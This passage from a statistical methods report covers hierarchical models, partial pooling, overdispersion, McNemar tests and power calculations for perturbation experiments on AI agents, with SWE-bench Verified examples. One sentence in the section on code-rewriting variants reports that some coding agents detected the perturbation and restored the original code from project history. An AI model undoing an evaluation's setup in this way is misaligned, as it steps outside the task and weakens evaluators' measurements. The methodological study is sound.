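Related tasks need two more terms, a level for the task family and an effect of the perturbation on that family. Without the family effect, the model counts a response shared by ten related tasks as ten independent pieces of evidence. If the families are unknown, Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, propose finding groups of similar prompts from numerical representations of their text. A seed that affects many tasks at once needs a term too, as does a session that produces many outcomes:

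log-odds = α + u + family level + seed level + (β + v + family effect) × condition

The configuration study's model has no v term, so it assumes that a change to the file has the same effect on the log-odds in all five tasks. Its conclusions therefore apply only to those tasks. Suppose the true effects vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even with unlimited sessions, the average over five tasks would have a standard error of 0.5/√5, or 0.22. A t interval would extend 0.62 on either side, or about 14 percentage points at a compliance rate of 64%. If the simulations gave every task the same effect, the simulated power also applies only to these five tasks.

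An unplanned finding shows how much the missing term can matter. The odds of compliance fell by 5.6% on average with each additional function the agent wrote in a session (odds ratio 0.944, 95% interval 0.937 to 0.951). When McMillan let this trend differ between the three tasks with many functions, the odds ratios were 1.005, 0.955 and 0.831. A t interval calculated from those three trends runs from 0.73 to 1.18. McMillan stresses this variation. Compliance clearly declined on two of the tasks, but three tasks are too few to predict what would happen on others.

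### Partial pooling and the number of runs per task

An evaluator who wants to know which tasks a perturbation affected could analyse each task separately, but the results would be very noisy. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that tasks with identical success probabilities can still have different observed pass rates after a few attempts. Assuming the same effect on every task removes the noise along with any real differences. *Partial pooling* is a compromise between the two:

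estimated effect on a task = w × its own observed effect + (1 − w) × average effect

w = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + noise variance)

With K runs per condition, the noise variance of the observed effect in log-odds is approximately 1/[K p₀(1 − p₀)] + 1/[K p₁(1 − p₁)]. Suppose a task passes 7 of 10 baseline runs and 3 of 10 perturbed runs. Its observed effect is −1.7, with a noise variance of 0.95. If the average effect is −0.5 and σᵥ is 0.5, the task's own data get a weight of 21% and the estimated effect is −0.75.

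The next table gives the number of runs per condition at which a task's own data get half the weight. The approximation is rough when success probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

| Success probability | σᵥ = 0.5 | σᵥ = 1.0 | σᵥ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 80% | 50 | 13 | 6 |
| 95% | 168 | 42 | 19 |

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, provide a rough guide to σᵥ for a large change. They fitted a logistic model to 29,923 agent runs on nine benchmarks, in which language models worked through different *scaffolds*, the programs that supply tools and turn a model's text into actions. The standard deviation was 2.41 for task levels and 1.03 for the interaction between task and scaffold. The effect of switching between two scaffolds therefore varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 1.03 × √2, or about 1.5. Rewording an instruction would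 probably have much more uniform effects, and testing it would probably need more runs.

Hardy and colleagues could estimate this interaction because several models attempted the same tasks with the same scaffolds. They rarely ran the same model on the same task with the same scaffold more than once, so they couldn't separate effects specific to that combination from random variation between runs.

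An experiment with one agent and one run per condition has the same problem. The shares of its four transition cells add up to one, so only three are free to vary. The model has at least four unknowns (α, β, σᵤ and σᵥ), so different combinations of values fit the data equally well. With two runs per condition, each task has nine possible results, from 0 passes in both conditions to 2 passes in both, which is enough in principle to separate task-specific effects from run noise.

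In practice, two runs per condition are rarely enough to show that effects differ between tasks. Suppose 100 tasks have a rerun disagreement rate of 30%, and the effects on their pass rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance of the observed task differences is then 0.01 from real variation plus 0.3/K from run noise, where K is the number of runs per condition. The estimate of this total variance has a relative standard error of about 14%. The 0.01 from real variation equals only one standard error with five runs per condition, 1.8 with ten and 2.8 with twenty. An evaluator therefore needs about 20 runs per condition to detect variation of this size, and more to identify which tasks have different effects.

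Partial pooling matters much less if the evaluator wants only the average paired difference and every task has the same number of runs. A t-test on the per-task differences already accounts for variation in the effect across tasks. The hierarchical model is more useful when tasks have unequal numbers of runs, when the experiment varies several factors at once, or when the evaluator wants estimates for individual tasks.

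### From the logistic model to the McNemar test

With one run per condition, the logistic model leads back to the discordant pairs. If the perturbation has the same effect on every task, so that v is zero, it multiplies the odds of success by e^β on each of them, and the ratio of fixes to breaks estimates that factor, as described for the McNemar test. *Conditional logistic regression* gives exactly this estimate, because it uses only the discordant pairs, in which the task's level cancels:

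**e^β = fixes / breaks**

In the example of 100 tasks with four fixes and ten breaks, the odds ratio is 0.4 and β is −0.92. The standard error of β is √(1/4 + 1/10), or 0.59, so the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.13 to 1.28. The score test of β = 0 in this regression, which uses the slope of the likelihood at zero, is McNemar's chi-square test.

An ordinary logistic regression with a separate, unrestricted level for each task gives an odds ratio of 0.16, the square of the correct estimate. It estimates each level from only two outcomes, so it overfits the levels and exaggerates the effect. Conditional regression avoids this bias by removing the levels, and a hierarchical model limits it by treating them as draws from a common distribution.

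### Converting log-odds to pass rates

The same change in log-odds has very different effects on easy and hard tasks. With β = −0.5, the odds of success fall to 61% of their previous value on every task, but the loss in success probability depends on the baseline:

| Baseline success probability | Under the perturbation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.8% | −12.2 |
| 80% | 70.8% | −9.2 |
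| 95% | 92.0% | −3.0 |
| 99% | 98.4% | −0.6 |

The coefficient β is a *conditional* effect, the change for a task at a given level. The *marginal* effect is the change in the average over all tasks. If task levels are centred on zero with the standard deviation of 2.41 that Hardy and colleagues found, β = −0.5 lowers the average pass rate from 50% to about 43%. A task at level zero loses 12 points, but the average loss is 7 because many tasks are so easy or so hard that they barely change. The odds ratio is 0.61 for every task but 0.76 when calculated from the two average pass rates. Both are correct, so a paper that reports an odds ratio should state whether it is conditional or marginal.

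To convert a fitted model into a paired difference, the evaluator uses each task's u and v to calculate its success probability in both conditions, subtracts one from the other and averages the differences over tasks. Repeating this for many draws from the posterior distribution gives an interval for the fixed benchmark. For tasks in general, the evaluator draws new values of u and v from their fitted distributions in each repetition. Setting u and v to zero gives the effect on a typical task, which people often mistake for the average effect.

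The average also depends on whether functions or tasks get equal weight. In the configuration study, 63% of Sonnet's functions complied when it had a configuration file, but the average of the five tasks' compliance rates was 71%. The two smallest tasks made up 40% of the sessions but only 4% of the functions. The sidebar task, where compliance was just 45%, produced the most functions.

### Overdispersion and the beta-binomial model

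If an agent passes a task with probability p on each of K independent runs, the number of passes follows a *binomial* distribution with variance K p(1 − p). *Overdispersion* means that the counts vary more than the model predicts. Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, began with a *Rasch model*, a standard tool in educational testing, in which the log-odds of success are the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. They then extended it to a *beta-binomial* model, in which the success probability for each combination of agent and task comes from a beta distribution centred on the Rasch prediction p. A single parameter κ controls how tightly the probabilities cluster around their predictions:

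variance of the number of passes = K p(1 − p) × [1 + (K − 1)/(κ + 1)]

The term in square brackets is the design effect for runs with a correlation of 1/(κ + 1). With ten runs and κ = 4, the variance is 2.8 times the binomial value. As κ grows, the model approaches the ordinary binomial one.

Buran and Čadek applied both versions to AIME 2025, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and to Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools. The beta-binomial version fitted much better on both. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard approaches substantially underestimated the uncertainty. This underestimation matters in a perturbation experiment, where the evaluator compares two similar agents and cares more about the error in their difference than about how many agents rank.

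*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can rediscover known security flaws, found the same pattern with four runs per model and flaw. Its beta-binomial Rasch model's predictive score was 155 units higher than the binomial version's (standard error 21). A more flexible model that let flaws differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones did not improve the score further. A small κ means that repeated runs agree more than independent ones would, as the variance formula shows, but the paper states the reverse.

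Overdispersion can occur even when every agent is perfectly consistent. A Rasch model assumes that a stronger agent has the same advantage in log-odds on every task, so the counts will not fit the model if one agent always passes a task that a generally stronger agent always fails. In a paired experiment, where conditions take the place of agents, this extra variation is the task-specific effect v.

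Extra variation can also come from something the runs share, such as the server version on a particular day. If the evaluator carries out all the runs of a task and condition in one batch, neither κ nor v can separate such a batch effect from a task-specific effect. Spreading the runs over several batches can separate them, because only the task-specific effect recurs in every batch.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends beta-binomial models for agents. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues ran four language models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, on GAIA's 165 tasks, with up to ten attempts per task and setting. On most tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A beta-binomial model with partial pooling predicted the results better than two binomial models, one with the same terms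 and one without reasoning effort.

Luettgau and colleagues argue that a binomial model fits such results poorly because it assumes that success rates have a single peak. That explanation is incomplete, because a normal distribution of log-odds with a standard deviation above about 1.4 can produce success rates with peaks near both 0% and 100%. Their binomial model includes a level for each task, but that level is the same for all four language models. The beta-binomial model gives each combination of model, task and effort its own success probability, which probably explains much of its advantage.

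A beta-binomial model can still give poor intervals. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used repeated judgments by language models to estimate the judges' error rates, then compared the estimates with human labels. On one benchmark, the beta-binomial intervals contained the true false-acceptance rate in 90% of settings, while the binomial intervals were about twelve times narrower and contained it in none of the 21 settings. On a harder version of the benchmark, the beta-binomial intervals contained the true rate in only 57% of settings.

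### How hierarchical models fail

**Tasks that always pass or always fail.** Ten passes in ten runs are compatible with any success probability above about 74%, so the data put no upper limit on the task's log-odds. The model still gives a finite estimate, but that estimate comes mostly from the assumed distribution. If a perturbation lowers a task's success probability from 99.9% to 99%, the log-odds fall by 2.3, yet all twenty runs would still pass about 90% of the time. The pass rate falls by less than one percentage point, and the data constrain that change much more tightly. Evaluators should therefore count the tasks with identical outcomes in every run and report effects as pass rates. McMillan had this problem with the two smallest tasks, which had only one or two functions per session, and left them out when comparing trends between tasks.

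A prior that assumes little variation between tasks can outweigh the data when each task has few runs. Luettgau and colleagues gave the standard deviation between subject domains a prior with 95% of its probability below 0.2, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds. The data outweighed the prior because each domain had thousands of questions. Ten runs per condition, at a success probability near 50%, would be too few to do this. If the standard deviation of task-specific effects were 0.1, a task's own data would get about 1% of the weight in estimating its effect.

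*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) includes a simulation that shows how a strong prior can determine the result of a comparison. Models A and B answered the same number of questions correctly on two large tasks, but on a small task of 200 questions, B answered 115 correctly and A answered 100. A bootstrap interval for the average difference included zero, while the Bayesian interval excluded it. The paper presents this as an advantage of the Bayesian method because B was truly better. But the prior carried as much weight as about 4,000 answers per task, and it assumed 52.5% accuracy for B and 50% for A. The Bayesian interval would still have favored B if both models had scored exactly 100 on the small task.

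A *prior predictive check* can catch such problems before the experiment. The evaluator simulates pass rates from the priors alone and checks whether they are plausible. After the experiment, refitting with wider and narrower priors shows how much the conclusions depend on them. If the posterior distribution of σᵥ looks just like its prior, the data contain almost no information about how effects vary.

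**Non-normal task effects.** A faulty tool may affect only the few tasks that need it. Suppose it lowers the success probability from 90% to 10% on 10 of 100 tasks and has no effect on the others. In log-odds, the effects have a mean of −0.44 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Under a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the fault would improve 37% of tasks, but it actually improves none.

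A *posterior predictive check* compares the real data with data sets simulated from the fitted model. The comparison should cover features that matter to the question, such as the number of tasks that always pass, the largest drops and the number of improvements. A plot of the task differences may reveal the problem sooner. A model with two groups of tasks, affected and unaffected, would fit the faulty-tool example better.

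The standard deviation of an effect between groups is hard to estimate from only a few groups. Even if an evaluator knew each group's effect exactly, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of those effects would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five groups, and from 0.5 to 6.3 times with three. The pooled analysis by Hardy and colleagues included 13 scaffolds, and its interval for the standard deviation between scaffolds still ran from 0.06 to 1.74. With so few groups, the prior for this standard deviation can determine the width of the interval for β. Leaving out one group at a time shows whether the result depends on a single group. The alternative is to give each group its own fixed effect and limit the conclusion to those groups.

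Software for Bayesian models also reports whether the calculation worked. It runs several random searches, called chains, and if they agree, a statistic called R̂ should be close to 1. Warnings about *divergences* mean the chains had trouble exploring some combinations of parameter values. A model can pass both checks and still describe the data badly.

*HiBayES* treats two models as equivalent if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. A very wide interval contains almost any narrow one, so a condition with hardly any data could easily appear equivalent to the baseline. Comparing separate intervals also ignores the pairing. An evaluator should calculate the interval for the paired difference and claim equivalence only if that whole interval lies within a margin chosen in advance, such as ±2 points.

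*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a simpler method, a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples tasks and then the runs within each task. Its intervals tend to be slightly too wide because the observed task averages already contain run noise, and resampling the runs adds it again. If a hierarchical model gives a much narrower interval than both this bootstrap and a t-test on task differences, the extra precision comes from the model's assumptions.

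*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods and found that hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than cluster bootstrap estimates. This stability alone does not show which method is better, because a strong prior can keep estimates stable even when they are wrong. A more direct test is to randomly divide the baseline runs into two groups, label one "perturbed", refit the model, and repeat the whole procedure many times. For a claim about the fixed benchmark, the 95% interval for the average paired difference should exclude zero in about 5% of these refits.

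## Power and the choice between more tasks and more runs: SWE-bench Verified

Before starting an experiment, an evaluator has to decide how many tasks and runs it needs. SWE-bench Verified provides good data for this decision. Each of its 500 tasks gives a coding agent a real issue from a GitHub project, and automated tests check the fix. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* tested three open models with two scaffolds, at the recommended temperature and at 0. It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in all.

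Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten full runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about 3.1 standard deviations, so ranges of this size are expected, and more runs would widen them. Setting the temperature to 0 left the standard deviation the same or higher in all six comparisons, though chance could explain the increase.

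Many tasks have success probabilities well away from 0 and 1. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of the tasks per run with the R2E-Gym scaffold. The researchers estimated that it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five, so the outcome would vary on about 37% of the tasks.

If scores from full runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. Published improvements are often no larger than these differences.

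### Nine full runs per condition

To plan a comparison, the researchers treat each full run's pass rate as one measurement. With K full runs per condition and a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/K). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.80 in total. Solving for K gives:

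**full runs per condition = 2 × (2.80 × σ / effect)²**

With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point effect takes 9 full runs per condition, and detecting a 1-point effect takes 36. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs. The formula treats σ as known. A t-test estimates σ from the data and requires about one more run per condition.

Ten runs of one agent give only a rough estimate of σ. The 95% interval extends from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate, so the number of runs needed for a 2-point effect could be from 5 to 30. The rerun disagreement rate is a better basis for estimating σ because it uses the outcome of every task. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to a disagreement rate of 2 × 500 × 0.015², or 22.5%.

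These experiments take a lot of compute. The 40,000 runs of the two self-hosted models took about 3,500 GPU-hours. At that rate, a comparison with nine runs of every task per condition takes nearly 800 GPU-hours, and one with 36 takes more than 3,100.

Changing the temperature is a perturbation, and ten runs per condition were enough to measure its effect. With the simpler scaffold, temperature 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's pass rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Devstral-2's rate rose from 63.5% to 63.8%, with a 95% interval for the change of about −1.0 to +1.6 points.

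The calculation is unpaired, since it compares two groups of total scores without matching results by task. Pairing would not add precision for a claim about these 500 tasks, because all the runs use the same tasks and σ therefore includes no variation from differences in task difficulty. For the same reason, the formula applies only to this fixed benchmark, and nine runs on it cannot show how much the effect would vary on other tasks.

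### The paired sample-size formula

A different formula gives the number of tasks for an experiment with one run per condition. The variance of the paired difference is the flip rate minus the squared effect, divided by the number of tasks. Requiring the effect to equal 2.80 standard errors gives:

**number of tasks = 7.85 × (flip rate − effect²) / effect²**

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calls this the McNemar-Connor formula, after McNemar's test and a 1987 paper by Connor. In Kotawala's example, two systems pass 65% and 60% of the tasks, with a correlation of 0.30 between their outcomes. The flip rate is 33%, so the comparison needs 7.85 × (0.33 − 0.0025)/0.0025, or about 1,028 tasks. If each system ran on a separate set of tasks, each set would need about 1,470 tasks.

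The number of tasks depends heavily on both quantities:

| Flip rate | 2-point effect | 5-point effect | 10-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,955 | 307 | 71 |
| 20% | 3,917 | 621 | 150 |
| 30% | 5,879 | 935 | 228 |

Suppose a perturbation slightly lowers the SWE-bench agents' success probability on every task, so that the flip rate is close to the rerun disagreement rate of 22.5%. Detecting a 2-point effect with one run per task in each condition would take about 4,400 tasks. Running 500 tasks nine times gives almost the same number of runs per condition, 4,500, but only the 4,400 separate tasks would support a claim about tasks in general.

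An evaluator can get the paired calculation wrong by adjusting the wrong sample size. For the example above, Kotawala describes a shortcut that multiplies 736 tasks per group by one minus the correlation, or 0.7, which gives 515, half the correct number. Kotawala reports that a textbook formula and two common programs, G*Power and R's pwr package, return 736. That is surprising, because a calculation for two groups should give about 1,470 each; 736 is the number for testing one pass rate against a known value. Multiplying 1,470 by 0.7 gives about 1,030, which is nearly right. Using the flip rate directly avoids the problem.

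### The resolution ratio

Kotawala also applies the formula to published rankings of language models. The *resolution ratio* is the number of questions in the benchmark divided by the number needed to detect a gap as large as the observed one with 80% power. Kotawala calls a ranking unresolved if the ratio is below 1.

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairwise rankings were unresolved. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 rankings between neighbours in the top ten were unresolved. That number rose to 6 when Kotawala allowed for correlation within the benchmark's 14 subjects.

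An unresolved ranking can still be statistically significant. On a benchmark of 10,042 questions, two models differed by 0.46 points, with p = 0.049 by the chi-square test and 0.054 by the exact test. The resolution ratio was about one half. A ratio of 1 requires an estimate 2.80 standard errors from zero, or a p-value of about 0.005.

Statisticians criticise a similar practice, calculating a study's power after the fact by assuming that the observed effect is the true one, because it only restates the p-value. A result with p = 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%, so low observed power cannot explain why a result was not significant. Kotawala instead uses the observed gap to estimate how large a benchmark would have to be to detect gaps of that size. But the ratio is also a transformation of the test statistic, as Kotawala acknowledges, so for a single pair it adds no information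 to the p-value.

Choosing the target effect in advance avoids this circularity. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest effect that a design detects with a stated power, here 80%. With 12,032 independent questions and a flip rate of 20%, this effect is about 1.1 points, regardless of the gap the evaluator later observes.

### Tasks and runs in one formula

The task-population variance from the start of this report allows a comparison between more tasks and more runs. With K runs per condition, each task's observed difference varies around its true effect because of run noise, and the true effects vary between tasks. Averaging over N independent tasks divides both variances by N:

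**variance of the paired difference = (task-effect variance + run variance / K) / N**

The run variance is the average of p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁), which equals the mean rerun disagreement rate of the two conditions. With one run per condition (K = 1), the expression in brackets equals the flip rate minus the squared effect, which gives the McNemar-Connor formula. For a claim about the benchmark alone, the task-effect variance is omitted from the expression.

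Milletarì and Kundu derive the same split for a single pass rate. In their simulated example of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the standard error for the task population is 7.3 points. Treating all 400 runs as independent tasks would give 2.5 points. Unlimited further runs on the same tasks would lower the standard error only from 7.3 to about 7.1 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. In a paired experiment those differences cancel, and the only remaining variation between tasks is in the effect, so adding runs keeps reducing the standard error for longer.

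Their study of a real agent compared a Qwen model's performance on five sets of about 100 business tasks before and after further training. On banking support, the pass rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, a gain of 14.5 points with a reported standard error of 1.2. The run variance can be roughly estimated from the pass rates and their own standard errors. Assuming 20 runs per task, run noise alone would give a standard error of 1.2 points here and would also match the reported value on each of the other four sets. The standard errors of the gains therefore seem to apply to the fixed benchmark.

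The effects clearly varied between tasks, though. On banking support, 69 tasks improved and 28 got worse. Individual 95% intervals for the change excluded zero on 46 of the 104 tasks, compared with about five expected by chance. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the gain when generalizing to similar tasks would be 2.3 points, nearly twice the reported one. The gain would still be about six standard errors from zero.

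### When extra runs stop helping

The next table uses the formula to calculate the minimum detectable effect, in percentage points, for 500 tasks with a run variance of 0.225, the typical value for SWE-bench Verified.

| Runs per condition | These 500 tasks | Similar tasks, effects vary by 10 points | Similar tasks, effects vary by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
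| 9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

"Vary by" refers to the standard deviation of the true effects. If that standard deviation is 20 points, no number of runs gives 80% power for a 2-point effect on similar tasks, and nine runs per condition give only about 42%. Runs and task effects contribute equally to the variance when K, the number of runs per condition, equals the run variance divided by the task-effect variance. That is 22 runs if effects vary by 10 points and about 6 if they vary by 20. Beyond that point, even unlimited additional runs would remove less than half of the remaining variance.

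Lamberti's experiment, with 36 R scripts and 13 runs of each per condition, passed this point for some models but not others. The last three columns below come from the reported minimum detectable effects and intraclass correlations of the paired differences.

| Model | Intraclass correlation | Minimum detectable effect with 13 runs (points) | With 1 run | With unlimited runs | With 13 runs on 72 tasks |
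|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-coder 30B | 0.95 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 20.8 | 14.7 |
| qwen2.5-coder 14B | 0.67 | 19.3 | 23.1 | 18.9 | 13.6 |
| gemma4 26B | 0.36 | 14.2 | 22.2 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| llama3.1 8B | 0.11 | 6.8 | 16.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

For qwen3-coder, going from one run to 13 lowered the minimum detectable effect by only half a point. Most of the variance came from which tasks were in the sample, since attaching the review comments to lines of code had no effect on the model's success rate with files of up to 100 lines but raised it by 23 to 83 points on the three groups of longer files. For llama3.1, whose results varied more from run to run, the extra runs more than halved the minimum detectable effect.

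Lamberti's original power calculation treated repeated runs of a task as independent and did not determine how many tasks the study needed. Based on a pilot of 42 pairs, it put the requirement at 55 pairs per model for one outcome and 92 per condition for another, and it recommended two runs per task and condition, or 72 pairs per model. The experiment had 468 pairs per model, which seemed more than enough. Lamberti discloses the problem and bases the minimum detectable effects on the observed variability between tasks, which avoids the circularity of observed power.

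Costs determine the best balance. With a fixed total number of runs R = NK per condition, the variance is (K × task-effect variance + run variance)/R, which is smallest when K = 1. If new tasks cost no more than new runs, the evaluator should therefore run as many tasks as possible once each. If preparing a task has a cost of its own, the best number of runs is:

K = √[(run variance / task-effect variance) × (cost of a new task / cost of one pair of runs)]

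If a new task costs as much to write and check as 50 pairs of runs, and effects vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, then with the SWE-bench run variance the best number of pairs per task, K, is about 17. An evaluator who has already used every task in a benchmark can only add runs, and as K grows, each added run does less to support a claim about tasks in general.

Several perturbed conditions often share one baseline. Because the baseline's error enters every comparison, it should get more runs than each perturbed condition. If run noise is similar in all conditions, the best ratio is the square root of the number of perturbed conditions, so a study with nine perturbations should run the baseline three times as often as each perturbed condition.

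### When more tasks do not help

Hardy and colleagues argue that adding tasks won't always fix an agent leaderboard, which seems to contradict the earlier advice. They analysed how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank models. They define *reliability* as the share of variance in the scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from lasting differences between the systems ranked.

To rank language models regardless of scaffold, they divide the error into three parts:

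error variance = model-by-task variance / tasks + model-by-scaffold variance / scaffolds + remaining variance / (tasks × scaffolds)

More tasks cannot reduce the middle term, which arises because some models do better with certain scaffolds. Most of the benchmarks included only two scaffolds. By the paper's estimates, even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

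In rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, every part of the error is divided by the number of tasks, and reliability was already between 0.935 and 0.994. A perturbation experiment on one agent also uses a fixed combination, so more tasks help there too. But high reliability doesn't mean that a benchmark can detect small effects. Reliability depends on how widely the ranked systems differ, so a benchmark can separate strong agents from weak ones without being able to detect a 2-point change in one of them.

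The argument does apply to a claim about agents in general. If A agents all attempt the same N tasks K times per condition, the variance of the average paired difference is:

agent-effect variance / A + task-effect variance / N + agent-by-task variance / (AN) + run variance / (ANK)

Only adding more agents reduces the first term. A researcher who tests a defence on one agent cannot estimate this term, no matter how many tasks they use.

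The choice of tasks also matters. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Tasks from one benchmark share features that favor certain models, much as tasks from one family can share a response to a perturbation. The estimates are uncertain because the study had so few scaffolds, but the reasoning follows from the formula.

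### Variants of the perturbation

Many perturbations have countless possible versions. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied whether coding agents still fix bugs after a program rewrites the surrounding code without changing its behavior, for example by swapping the branches of a condition, renaming variables or adding code that never runs. They tested four models in two scaffolds on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. For each task, each agent made 20 runs on the original code and one run on each of 20 rewritten variants.

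The choice of one run per variant follows from the same kind of variance formula. On a single task with V variants and K runs of each, the average success rate under the perturbation has a variance of:

variant variance / V + run variance / (VK)

Here the run variance is the average of p(1 − p) across the variants. For a fixed total of R = VK runs, the second term is the same however the evaluator divides them, and the first term is smallest with as many variants as possible. If the success probability averages 70% and varies between variants with a standard deviation of 20 points, then twenty variants with one run each give a standard error of 10.2 points, five variants with four runs each give 12.8, and a single variant with 20 runs gives 22.0. Using a single run per variant introduces no bias, because the run's expected outcome is that variant's success probability.

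With one run per variant, the evaluator can't tell whether some variants are much harder than others or the agent is simply inconsistent. Finding the most harmful variants therefore takes repeated runs of each. A few runs per variant may also be better if someone has to write and check each variant by hand, by the same cost formula as for tasks.

Each task in this study had its own variants, so the variation between variants averages out over tasks. Adding tasks would not average it out if every task shared the same variants, as the simulated shoppers shared the reworded messages.

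Rewriting the code lowered the average success rate in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and six of the 95% intervals excluded zero. The largest loss was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, and three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. Mahmud and colleagues state that their intervals cover only run-to-run variation on these tasks, and a loss so concentrated in three tasks could be quite different on another set.

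They conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model and scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with one scaffold and 5.5 with the other, while MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 with the first and 0.5 with the second. At the average success rates in the study, run noise could give each estimate a standard error of up to about 2 points, so the change in the models' order may be partly due to chance.

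Twenty runs per condition are far too few to detect modest changes in individual tasks. An interval can exclude zero only if the success rate changes by roughly 25 points or more, and just 14 of the 432 intervals excluded zero. If no task had changed and the intervals had exactly 95% coverage, about 22 would have excluded zero by chance. Detecting a fall in one task's success probability from 80% to 70% would take about 290 runs per condition.

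Some agents also noticed the rewriting and undid it. In one run, the agent found the changes in the project's history and restored the original code. If an agent undid a perturbation in 20% of runs, the average effect would shrink by a fifth, and the experiment would need 1.56 times as many runs to detect it.

### Power by simulation

The formulas rely on a normal approximation, which fails when few tasks flip. For example, the planning table gives 71 tasks for a 10-point effect with a flip rate of 10%. Because the effect equals the flip rate, all the flips go in the same direction. An exact McNemar test is then significant if at least six tasks flip. With 71 tasks, the probability of that is 73%, so the power is below the intended 80%.

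A simulation, like McMillan's for the configuration files, can estimate power for the same test that the evaluator plans to run. It needs a baseline success probability for each task, ideally based on pilot runs, and a rule for how the perturbation changes that probability. With 2,000 repetitions and a true power of 80%, the standard error of the power estimate is about 0.9 percentage points.

The simulation should include whatever the real experiment will contain, such as related tasks, shared seeds or failed runs. The evaluator should also try several patterns of effects, because power can differ even when the average effect is the same. For example, a tool fault may break a few tasks, while a reworded prompt may slightly lower every task's success probability. Running the simulation with no effect checks the false-positive rate.

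Pass rates from a short pilot are poor estimates of success probabilities. A task that the agent solved in all three pilot runs would get a probability of 100%, although its true value might be 80%. The simulated agent would then be too consistent and the estimated power too high. Partially pooling the pilot results, as in a hierarchical model, reduces this error.

Another approach is to resample real outcomes, which preserves the mix of easy and hard tasks. Kotawala did this for three pairs of models, drawing as many questions as the paired formula required. The McNemar test was significant in about 80% of 1,000 trials, as intended. But resampling also preserves the observed difference, so it measures power for an effect of that size. If the observed difference is too large by chance, a power projection from the same data will be too optimistic. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination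 as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, used a bootstrap projection of power to judge which differences between five ways of coordinating agents could be detected with 100 forecasting questions. No pairwise difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction.

### Small studies exaggerate the effects they detect

Low power also distorts significant results. Suppose a perturbation truly raises an agent's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 2 points, and full runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one full run per condition, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, so an estimate is significant only if it is at least 4.2 points in either direction, which is more than twice the size of the true effect.

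| Full runs per condition | Power for a true 2-point effect | Smallest significant estimate (points) | Average size of a significant estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 37% | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 81% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

With one run, about 1% of the significant results would have the wrong sign. The estimates are unbiased if the evaluator reports all of them. Selecting the significant ones causes the exaggeration, which affects anyone who reads only about the perturbations that "worked". Choosing the best of several runs has a similar effect, since the highest of ten full runs with this standard deviation is on average 2.3 points above the agent's true pass rate.

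The error can carry over into the next study. An evaluator who uses the 5.3-point estimate as the target effect would calculate that two full runs per condition are enough, but that design has only 27% power to detect the true 2-point effect. A safer target is the smallest effect that would change a decision, such as whether to deploy a defence.

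## How published studies report uncertainty

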